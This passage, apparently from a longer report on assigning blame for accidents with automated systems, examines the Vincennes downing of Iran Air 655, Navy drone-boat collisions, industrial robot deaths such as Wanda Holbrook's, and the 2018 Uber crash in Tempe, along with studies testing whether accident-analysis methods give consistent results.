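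Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, which the Pentagon published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Fogarty had unusually good evidence. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and weapons, had recorded the airliner's path second by second, along with most of the buttons that operators pressed. The recordings contradicted what the crew reported afterwards:

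| | Aegis recordings | Crew's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet at launch, and climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III only, which any aircraft may use | Also Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The nearby frigate *Sides* also detected the airliner climbing and sending the Mode III reply, so a fault in the cruiser's radar or recorder is very unlikely.

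A plausible source of the false Mode II reply is a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator selected the airliner on the display as it took off, which pointed the IFF equipment at the airport. The airliner's symbol moved across the display as it flew on, but the area from which the equipment accepted replies stayed at the airport. The operator had to move that area by hand and did not do so for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so the equipment could have picked up a reply from the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification.

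The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from one operator, whose console should have shown the altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new data to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused range with altitude, since the range was falling. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the wreckage fell.

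Some of the crew's figures may also have come from a different aircraft. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474, which then changed to 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship's data link used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the *Vincennes* briefly called up that track, which showed a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131 but did not discuss the reuse of 4474 in the published opinions. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and the recordings are not enough to tell because they do not cover what Rogers and the senior air-defence adviser called up on their own displays.

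The displays made these mistakes harder to catch. The large screens Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles, so Rogers depended on what people called out while also directing a gun battle. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. An officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

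### How far the error lay with people

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Fogarty attributed the mistakes to the crew but found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the crew had made the mistakes but left out the finding on culpability.

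Two senior officers reviewed the report and disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered each mistake and judged that none had been critical. He reasoned, for example, that the crew would still have treated the aircraft as a possible enemy without the false IFF reply. He named Iran's actions as the proximate cause, because Iranian boats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into it. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and criticised the air-defence adviser for passing it on without looking at the readout.

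Crowe in effect applied the but-for test to each error separately, which can miss errors that act together, as with the robot's brake and speed limit. If Rogers had known both that the aircraft was climbing and that it was giving only a Mode III reply, the case for its being an F-14 would have been much weaker. The captain of the *Sides* judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because of its course relative to his ship. The *Sides* was not in a gun battle, so the comparison is unfair to Rogers, but it shows that the available data allowed a different conclusion.

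The finding that Aegis worked as designed does not rule out faults in the requirements. Designers had the IFF equipment keep monitoring one place while the symbol on the display moved away, and they left altitude off the large screens. Both choices could count as faults of this kind. Fogarty's recommendations support this reading, because he asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted further work on the displays to help captains make rapid decisions.

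Fogarty's opinions mostly concern the ship, but the report also contains evidence about higher levels of command. Under a task-force directive, operators labelled all aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they learned otherwise, so the airliner was presumed to be an enemy before anyone made a mistake. This rule resembles the Patriot's overly broad missile criteria, except that people applied it. Crist ordered a correction to the directive. Fogarty also recommended training crews to identify commercial flights in a war zone and requesting changes to air routes over the Gulf.

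Later critics have gone further. US Deadly Events' *1988 — July 3, USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655* lists a 1992 Newsweek article by John Barry and Roger Charles called "Sea of Lies". Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* contrasts the straightforward story on the tapes with "confusion and disorder" in the ship's command centre. Other critics have blamed Rogers for pursuing the gunboats too aggressively. The investigation partly supports them, because it found that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, although the findings of fact mention this in a single line and the executive summary leaves it out. But Rogers's superiors had sent the ship towards the gunboats and given permission to open fire, so a fair criticism would have to include them.

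The recordings also contradicted the Pentagon's initial account. Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual air corridor, but the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted both claims. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to rely on several witnesses who sincerely but wrongly remembered the aircraft descending.

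### The drone boat accidents of 2025

The public record is much thinner for the US Navy's recent accidents with autonomous boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The two boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water.

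Reuters' explanation for both accidents relies on one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment.

The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching a motionless grey one fast from its starboard side before they collide. The footage cannot show whether the black boat failed to detect the grey one, detected it but received the wrong command, or followed an instruction that somebody should have cancelled.

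After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit suspended a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, according to two of Reuters' sources. The Pentagon did not explain the decision, and L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety, so the suspension does not show that the company was at fault. If the failure lay in the communication between two companies' systems, each system might have passed its own tests. The towing accident raises the simpler setup question of why the drone's engine could respond to commands while a crewed boat was towing it.

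### What military inquiries make hard

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to attributing blame in these cases. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary*, the Air Staff writes the RAF's public accident summaries for non-specialists. The Tornado summary includes only five of the board's 12 recommendations. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and so are the Patriot's exact criteria for identifying missiles. There is good reason to keep the criteria secret, since an enemy could use them to fool the system, but without them outsiders cannot check whether a narrower set would have spared the Tornado and still caught a real missile. The *Vincennes* report is much more open, although censors removed names, some technical details and several recommendations.

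An opponent may also hold some of the evidence. Iran was best placed to recover the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage. Fogarty's team had to request them through diplomatic channels and finished its report without them.

The services also investigate themselves. Fogarty, who investigated the downing of Iran Air Flight 655, was Central Command's director of policy and plans. Crist, the head of that command, appointed him and then reviewed his findings, although the command's own task force had approved the decision to fire and issued the "assumed enemy" directive. Fogarty concluded that the task-force commander had exercised good judgement. He may have been right, but an outside investigator would have been more convincing. Crist did report an administrative censure of one person, whose name is redacted, but the defence secretary ordered the censure withdrawn in a memorandum printed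 with the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

Fogarty released data that embarrassed both the crew and Crowe, so this was not a simple cover-up. The conflict of interest more likely affected which questions the inquiry pursued. It examined the operators' actions second by second but covered their superiors' decisions in a few paragraphs.

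The weapons' manufacturers are mostly absent from these accounts. All four people Fogarty named as formal parties to the investigation were on the military side. The Navy's Aegis programme office helped analyse the tapes, even though it had a stake in the system's reputation. The Defense Science Board heard from Raytheon about the Patriot's performance and from Lockheed Martin about its planned successor, but the public summary does not separate what they said from the panel's own conclusions. The Tornado summary mentions no manufacturer, so readers do not learn who designed an IFF system that could lose power without warning the crew, or whether anyone asked the designers to explain this.

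## Industrial robots: deaths during setup, repair and maintenance

Workplace regulators and civil courts publish far more about factory accidents than armed forces do about their own accidents, and researchers have counted deaths involving industrial robots over several decades. In the main American count, more than half of the victims died while somebody was repairing or clearing the robot, not during normal production.

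### What the counts show

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the US register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot had been involved. This left 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them the robot hit the person while moving under its own power, and 34 of the 41 involved robots that were fixed in place. Maintenance was recorded in 24 cases (59 per cent). The specific task was recorded in 17 of those cases, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

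The share of deaths where maintenance was mentioned rose from 8 of 19 in the first half of the period to 16 of 22 in the second. Better records may explain much of this increase. The register allowed longer descriptions from 2011, and the share of records that included the type of robot also rose, from 10 of 19 to 20 of 22. The total of 24 maintenance deaths is probably an undercount, because the shorter early descriptions may have left maintenance out.

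A fence keeps people away from a stationary robot during normal running, so most people within its reach are there because something needs attention. These figures therefore do not show that maintenance staff are careless. Comparing risks would require data on how many hours people spend inside the fence, which Layne did not have.

Even the total is uncertain. EHS Today reported that researchers at the same federal institute, NIOSH, had earlier identified at least 61 deaths over a shorter period, from 1992 to 2015. Layne excluded records that mentioned a robot only as part of the person's usual job, which may explain some of the difference.

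Injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 accidents in the US workplace regulator's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022, 54 of them involving stationary robots. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019.

### How a robot cell protects people

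A robot arm usually works inside a cell, an enclosed area with its own equipment and safeguards. The robot's maker supplies the arm and its controller. An integrator, often a separate company, combines robots, fixtures, fences and control programs into a production line, which the employer runs.

| Safeguard | How it protects people | Who is mainly responsible | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Keeps people out of the arm's reach | Integrator | People can climb over it |
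| Interlocked gate | Stops machinery when somebody opens it | Integrator | Stops only the machinery connected to it |
| Lockout | A technician cuts the power and fits a personal lock so that nobody can restore it | Employer for the procedure, technician for the lock | Impossible if the task needs power |
| Teaching mode | A technician moves the arm slowly from a handheld control, usually at up to 250 millimetres per second | Robot maker | May not affect neighbouring robots |
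| Emergency stop | Halts the machine when somebody presses it | Robot maker and integrator | Somebody must notice the danger in time |
| Safety-rated control software | Checks limits such as speed and position, and stops the robot if it exceeds them or the check itself fails | Robot maker supplies it, integrator configures it | Covers only the conditions somebody specified |

Robot makers and integrators follow ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. According to The Robot Report, Part 1 is for robot makers and Part 2 covers the design of complete cells. The 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011. According to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, its updates mainly make explicit the functional safety requirements that the earlier text only implied. These requirements cover how reliably a protective function, such as a gate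 that stops the arm when opened, must work.

Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* lists the other main changes. The standard now divides robots into classes with different requirements and tests, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. It also incorporates earlier guidance on loading parts by hand and on collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls, also lists a new section on local and remote control. Such rules are meant to stop anyone from starting a robot remotely while a technician controls it from inside the cell.

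Explicit requirements give investigators a firmer basis for assessing a cell. But Part 2 still relies heavily on the risk assessment by the integrator, who may have to decide how much of a line should stop when someone opens one gate. That decision became the main issue in the Holbrook case.

### Robert Williams, 1979

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, was the first person killed by a robot, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. The one-ton machine retrieved parts from storage, but people at the plant considered it too slow. Williams was fetching a part by hand when the machine's arm struck his head and killed him. Layne adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found his body for 30 minutes.

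The museum's account mentions no broken part. The death could be attributed to human action, since Williams was within reach of a machine that was still running. His family blamed the design, claiming that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. After two and a half hours, a jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million.

The design explanation seems stronger, because a slow robot gives people an obvious reason to fetch parts themselves, but the size of an award does not show which missing safeguard the jurors thought decisive. The verdict also reveals little about Ford, because Michigan law generally makes workers' compensation the only remedy against an employer, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan explained in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2020). Families therefore tend to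 sue makers and integrators, and the judgments can leave the employer's contribution unexamined.

### Wanda Holbrook, 2015

Wanda Holbrook, a 57-year-old maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015 at Ventra Ionia Main, a car-parts factory in Ionia, Michigan. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), Judge Hala Jarbou of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan set out the most likely course of events, most of which both sides accepted. Her account is more ordinary than early coverage such as Nextgov's *A Rogue Robot is Blamed For Human Colleague’s Gruesome Death* (2017) suggested.

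The integrator, Prodomax, had built a line that welded trailer hitches. Retractable walls divided it into zones. A robot in the loading zone placed parts in fixtures in the welding zone, and a robot in the unloading zone took the parts out. The walls were partly lowered during production so the robots could reach across.

1. The unloading robot reached into the welding zone for a hitch, but the hitch was misaligned. The robot stopped, stretched across the lowered wall.
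2. Holbrook went into the unloading zone through its door, which shut down that zone only. To free the robot, she needed to stand in the welding zone and steer it with its handheld control.
3. The procedure was to go back out, request entry at the welding zone's own door, wait for a green light and lock the door open. Holbrook climbed over the lowered wall instead.
4. Because the welding zone's door stayed shut, the zone kept its power and the wall on the loading side stayed down.
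5. Holbrook moved the unloading robot away. The sensors then apparently reported an empty fixture although it still held a hitch, and the loading robot swung in with another part and crushed her head.

The mechanical explanation is the misaligned hitch and sensors so sensitive that a four-millimetre shift could make a full fixture look empty. The software explanation is that opening one door stopped only one zone. Within hours of the death, the line had a new program that shut down at least the three zones involved when any door opened. The human explanation is the climb over the wall.

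Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a summary that matches Holbrook's death but does not name her, differs from the court's version on one important point. In the summary, the unloading robot was still inside the welding zone when the loading robot entered, although the programming was supposed to keep them from being there together. If that is right, an interlock also failed, which is a fault missing from the court's version. A time-stamped log of the robots' positions would show whether both were in the zone at once.

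Michigan's workplace regulator issued the employer one serious citation because an employee had entered the line without lockout. It proposed a $7,000 fine, and inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. But a lock on the door Holbrook used would have left the loading robot running. Only the full lockout procedure at the welding zone's door would have protected her.

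Ventra stopped paying workers' compensation in April 2016, arguing that Holbrook had been acting outside the scope of her employment. It later settled with her husband, William Holbrook, for $125,000. He separately sued Prodomax, robot companies, and Flex-N-Gate, the Ventra affiliate that had ordered the line. Law360 reported that one robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines had been involved.

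### What the court decided about the integrator

William Holbrook argued that programming the line to shut down zone by zone was negligent, and that the program was not a product, partly because Prodomax had written it after installing the line. Judge Jarbou ruled that the program was part of the line's design because it determined how the line worked, regardless of where or when Prodomax wrote it. The ordinary negligence claim therefore failed, and Michigan's cap on product liability damages applied. The classification thus affected how much money was at stake, though an engineer might reasonably have called the same programming "setup" rather than design. The law firm Faegre Drinker cautioned in *Software Liability* (2022) that the ruling may be an outlier, because courts have largely found that software is not a product.

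Prodomax then argued that it was not liable because Holbrook had misused the line. Her husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse, but under Michigan law misuse protects a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to stop people from crossing between zones. The wall rose only 37 inches above a platform right in front of it. Jarbou rejected the defence, concluding that Prodomax had foreseen the climb.

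The ruling counted a precaution against the company that took it. This may seem unfair, but the opposite rule would reward integrators for not thinking about how people behave. The test also covers misuse that a manufacturer should have known about. The ruling did not make Prodomax liable. Jarbou allowed that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, and left open the claims about its design.

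Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate also disagreed about who should pay Flex-N-Gate's legal bills. This depended on whose standard contract terms applied, and in a later opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan left part of that question to a jury. The outcome would show how the companies had divided the risk in 2013, but not why the robot moved.

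### Two analyses of the same facts

The regulator's citation is close to what a short root-cause report would conclude. A control-structure analysis, such as CAST, would use the same facts differently:

| Fact | Root-cause report | Control-structure analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook climbed the wall | The unsafe act that led to the death | An action to explain, given the low wall and the longer official route |
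| Nobody locked out the welding zone | The root cause, with training and enforcement as the remedy | A reason to ask how the employer checked what people did when they cleared jams |
| The sensors reported an empty fixture | A contributing factor, with adjustment as the remedy | False feedback to the controller, which had no way to detect a person |
| One door stopped one zone | Background, because the line worked as designed | An inadequate control that the integrator chose and the customer accepted |
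| The stopped robot lay across the wall | Probably left out | The fault that required a repair also kept the wall from rising |

In STAMP's terms, the controller had a wrong process model. It treated a closed door as proof that nobody was in the welding zone, and a sensor reading as proof that the fixture held no parts. Holbrook may have had a wrong model too, if she assumed that the loading robot would stay away while a hitch was in the fixture, but nobody can now check what she assumed.

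The methods differ in how far they tend to lead an analyst beyond the immediate events. An analyst using Ladkin's completeness test would notice that climbing the wall was not enough to cause the death, and could add the sensor reading and the shutdown rule to the graph. An analyst using the control structure would find it harder to stop before considering Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate. William Holbrook's lawyers said that Flex-N-Gate employees had taken part in testing and accepting the equipment, so the analyst would ask whether anybody questioned the shutdown rule during that process.

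A single shutdown zone would probably have saved Holbrook, but if every small jam stopped the whole line, people would have more reason to avoid opening a door at all. An analyst who recommended the change would need to check how people responded to it.

### South Korea, 2023

In November 2023 a robot crushed a man to death at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check the machine. *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (The Korea Times, 2023) relayed an early report that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was handling.

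A police official rejected this, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. The robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and security video showed the man near the machine holding a box, which probably triggered it. Police said early evidence pointed to human error more than to a problem with the machine, though they were still looking for technical defects and safety issues.

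The official's explanation is convincing but does not address the safeguards. A machine that recognises only boxes does not look for people, so it cannot mistake a person for a box. It is unclear from the reports why the arm could move at full force with somebody in reach, whether the cell had a gate, or whether the man could have tested the sensors at reduced speed. "Human error" could mean that he ignored a safe way to do the test, or that nobody had given him one.

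South Korean prosecutors took a different view of foreseeability from Jarbou's when considering an earlier death. In April 2022 a machine that supplied milk crates caught and killed a worker at a Maeil Dairies plant in Pyeongtaek. In January 2025 they cleared the company's chief executive and three safety managers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges*, prosecutors found the accident unforeseeable because the worker had approached through a narrow pallet inlet, "an abnormal route".

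The two decisions are not directly comparable, because the prosecutors were considering criminal charges against individuals and Jarbou a company's defence to a civil claim. Still, an unusual route does not by itself make an accident unforeseeable. Investigators would need to know whether the inlet was wide enough that someone might be tempted to enter through it, and whether anyone had done so before.

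### Accidents in 2025

A death in Japan resembles Holbrook's. The Shizuoka Labour Bureau's list of fatal accidents, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, includes an agency worker at a vehicle-equipment factory. In June 2025, while operating the line, the worker leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker, who died on 7 January 2026.

The entry does not give a cause. The robot may have moved on a false sensor reading, as in Michigan, or been running its normal cycle with nothing to stop it when a person leaned in. The worker may also have broken a rule. Because the worker came from an agency, investigators would also need to find out whether the agency or the factory had provided the training.

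In January 2025, a robotic arm at a food-packaging manufacturer in Queensland reactivated, knocked a worker over and pressed down. The worker survived with three broken ribs. The company pleaded guilty to failing in its primary safety duty, and a magistrates court sentenced it on 29 July 2026. The summary by the state's Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor points to missing arrangements for isolating the machine from its power. The worker had no lockout procedure to bypass, so the employer's failure came first, regardless of what made the arm restart.

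### When "the worker bypassed the lockout" is not enough

These deaths often involve lockout failures. Layne describes four deaths investigated by NIOSH or its state partners, and in all of them the robot still had power or nobody had locked it out properly. In another Michigan death, summarised by Michigan State University, the technician had not put a personal lock on the gate key. Coworkers found the gate closed, the key inserted and the machine in automatic mode. A personal lock would very likely have prevented that death.

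Inexperience is a poor general explanation for why workers skip safety steps. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) examines the death of a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience. Many at the plant considered the operator among the best at working with its robots. Skilled people clear more jams, and each shortcut that causes no harm may make the next one seem safer.

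Some tasks also cannot be done with the power off. Holbrook needed the robot powered on to steer it out of the way, and the man in Goseong was checking whether sensors worked. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an integrator says setup and maintenance need deliberate attention from trained people, typically with the robot powered up. For such work, an investigator has to ask what protection was available instead of a full lockout.

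The layout of a cell can also lead people to take shortcuts. At one Michigan plant where a robot killed a worker, the handheld controls sat on top of a panel on the far side of the gate, and employees had to cross the cell to get them, according to Michigan State University.

Managers may also know about the shortcut. A maintenance worker at the car-parts maker Matcor Automotive went through a light curtain to fix a robot cell without locking it out, and the robot permanently injured the worker. According to OHS Insider, the court found that the practice there was to skip lockout for a "quick fix" and use it only for longer jobs. It fined the company $270,000 in 2016.

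Prodomax made the best counterargument, that no integrator can design out every way for a determined person to defeat a safeguard. That is correct, and a worker who ignores a quick, well-enforced procedure bears real responsibility. Investigators can test whether the procedure was quick and well enforced by timing the official route, counting how often the line jammed, looking for repairs with no matching entry in the gate records, and asking the other shifts what they do. Prodomax said it had never received a report of anyone climbing the walls before Holbrook's death. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because a technician who saved a few minutes that way had little reason to report it.

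## Do investigators using the same method agree? Tests on the Uber crash

Two investigators can study the same accident with the same method and blame different people. To find out how often this happens, researchers give several analysts the same accident and compare their answers. The level of agreement is called inter-rater reliability. Some of these studies use the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. This crash is suitable because the car recorded it in detail and software, setup and an operator all contributed to it.

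### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed her at 39 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, which rules out a hardware fault.

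The car's sensors did detect Herzberg. The radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
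| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never calculated that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The code worked as Uber's engineers had designed it, so the fault was in the software requirements. Uber knew about the hazard, because it trained its operators to watch for people crossing in the wrong place.

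The computer detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, it could not prevent the collision without braking harder than Uber allowed. One rule made it wait one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over, and it gave the operator no warning during that second. Another rule stopped it from braking hard just to soften a collision it could not prevent. So 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

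It is tempting to blame the one-second delay. But without the delay, the second rule would still have kept the computer from braking hard. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began, travelling at 43 mph, which allows a rough estimate of what harder braking would have done:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 39 mph |
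| The most Uber allowed (7 m/s², increasing by 5 m/s² each second) | About 30 mph |
| The same maximum, increasing by 20 m/s² each second, as Uber allowed after the crash | About 22 mph |
| All the braking the road surface allowed (0.92 g), at once | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

These figures do not account for the brakes' response time or Herzberg's movement. They suggest that the limits on braking mattered at least as much as the delay. Neither the delay nor the second rule alone passes the but-for test for the collision. Even if both had been removed, the car would probably still have hit her, but at a lower speed.

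Switching off Volvo's own emergency braking was a setup decision, and it passes the test more easily. Uber had arranged for Volvo's system to shut down whenever its own was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian detection worked. However, when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

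The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, the operator looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the driving time, the last time from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. In an interview, the operator described using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input.

An attentive operator would very likely have avoided the collision or made it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculates that the car would have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. This estimate seems cautious, since by the usual formula for stopping distance the operator had about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

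Uber's management had made such inattention more likely and harder to notice. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, and in autumn 2017 it cut staffing from two operators per car to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though their few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. People are also bad at monitoring machines that seldom fail, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times.

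### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of distraction by a personal phone. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all resulting from a poor safety culture
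- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The probable cause does not mention the software, and the contributing factors include it only indirectly, through Uber's risk assessment. Of the 19 detailed findings, however, 11 concern Uber's technology or management and only two concern the operator's conduct. All six recommendations are addressed to organisations. Anyone who read only the probable cause would conclude that the crash was mostly the fault of the operator, whom prosecutors later charged.

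Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that the operator watched a show while supervising the car because the same trip had gone safely 73 times before. Those safe trips explain the behaviour but don't excuse it, since the operator knew that Uber banned phones. They are also a reason Uber should have expected it.

### Eight methods, one set of early facts

Before the NTSB finished its investigation, *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) applied eight methods to the crash, including a fault tree, AcciMap and CAST. Stanton did the work for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity that needed a method for its trial of road collision investigation in England.

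| Method | Highest level reached | What it brought out |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Uber's engineers and the design of operators' shifts | Herzberg crossed in the wrong place, Volvo's braking was off and the operator reacted too late |
| AcciMap | International standards bodies | Uber's dispute with California over test permits, encouragement from Arizona's governor, and competition to launch the first fully self-driving car |
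| CAST | International standards bodies and Volvo | Volvo let Uber switch off its safety system, no regulation required a risk assessment, and the operator got no warning |

The fault tree is the easiest to follow, but it overstates how necessary some of the causes were. Stanton used only AND gates, reasoning that the tree represented a real event. That works for the three main branches, since the collision probably would not have happened without all of them. But the tree also uses an AND gate under the operator's late reaction, to join the television show, the duty to monitor the tablet and the lack of a warning. Read literally, this means the operator would have reacted in time without the tablet duty, which is implausible because the operator was not using the tablet.

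The AcciMap led to recommendations at every level, from new international standards to putting phones in the glovebox before setting off. Others included permits for road tests and two operators in each car. Some of the AcciMap's links would be hard to check. For example, it connects Arizona's decision to welcome Uber with the economic growth that officials expected, but Stanton says only that the decision "may have been based" on this.

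Stanton's CAST analysis found mostly control failures and few feedback failures. The NTSB's final report makes this doubtful. Uber had cameras that could have shown its managers what operators were doing, but it hardly used them. An analyst with the final report would probably have treated this feedback failure as central.

The preliminary facts caused other problems. Stanton describes the road as unlit, but the NTSB found enough street lighting to see Herzberg. He says Volvo's system was disabled because of worries about an erratic ride, but Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the reasons were radar interference and conflicting brake commands. None of the eight analyses mentions the one-second delay or the discarded positions. Stanton warned that details might change but thought this unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. Such changes clearly affect which causes an analyst finds, though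 they might not affect which diagram is easiest to read.

Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, all human factors experts, then rated the methods. They preferred AcciMap, which they considered quick and easy to use, and rated CAST as slow and difficult. *Models and methods for collision analysis*, a journal version of the comparison, also recommends AcciMap.

The experts gave informed opinions about the methods but did not test whether analysts using the same method agree. One set of criteria came from the work of Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and Stanton acknowledges that AcciMap's good score on those criteria is perhaps no surprise. But the experts did not favour EAST-BL, a method Stanton helped to develop, which suggests that they were not simply promoting their own work.

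They also rated the evidence for reliability and validity as high for fault trees and medium for AcciMap, and entered "N/A" for CAST. Stanton cites no study to support the high rating, so it is weak evidence that two people investigating the same accident would draw the same tree.

### Thirty analysts and the same crash

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a test in which thirty people who worked in safety or human factors attended workshops in Queensland, Australia. They learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet, which links contributing factors to the tasks people and machines perform. After practising each method on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster, they worked alone for an hour under exam conditions, using it to analyse the Uber crash. Four weeks later they did everything again.

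The researchers compared each participant's two analyses. For ten experienced participants, they also compared each one's second analysis with those of the other nine.

The exercise had two parts for each method. With AcciMap, analysts placed 37 contributing factors on eight levels and then drew links between them. With CAST, they assigned 17 factors to 14 control and feedback channels and then classified each failure. With AcciNet, they assigned 35 factors to 19 tasks and classified those.

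Measuring agreement is harder than it looks, because analysts agree about most of the links that neither of them would draw. Suppose Ana and Ben each consider 100 possible links between factors. Each draws ten, and five of these are the same. Treating Ana's answers as a prediction of Ben's gives four counts:

| | Ben draws the link | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana draws the link** | 5 hits (H) | 5 false alarms (F) |
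| **Ana does not** | 5 misses (M) | 85 correct rejections (C) |

They agree on 90 of the 100 links, which sounds excellent. But the hit rate, H / (H + M), is only 0.5, because Ana found half of Ben's links. The Matthews correlation uses all four counts:

(H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

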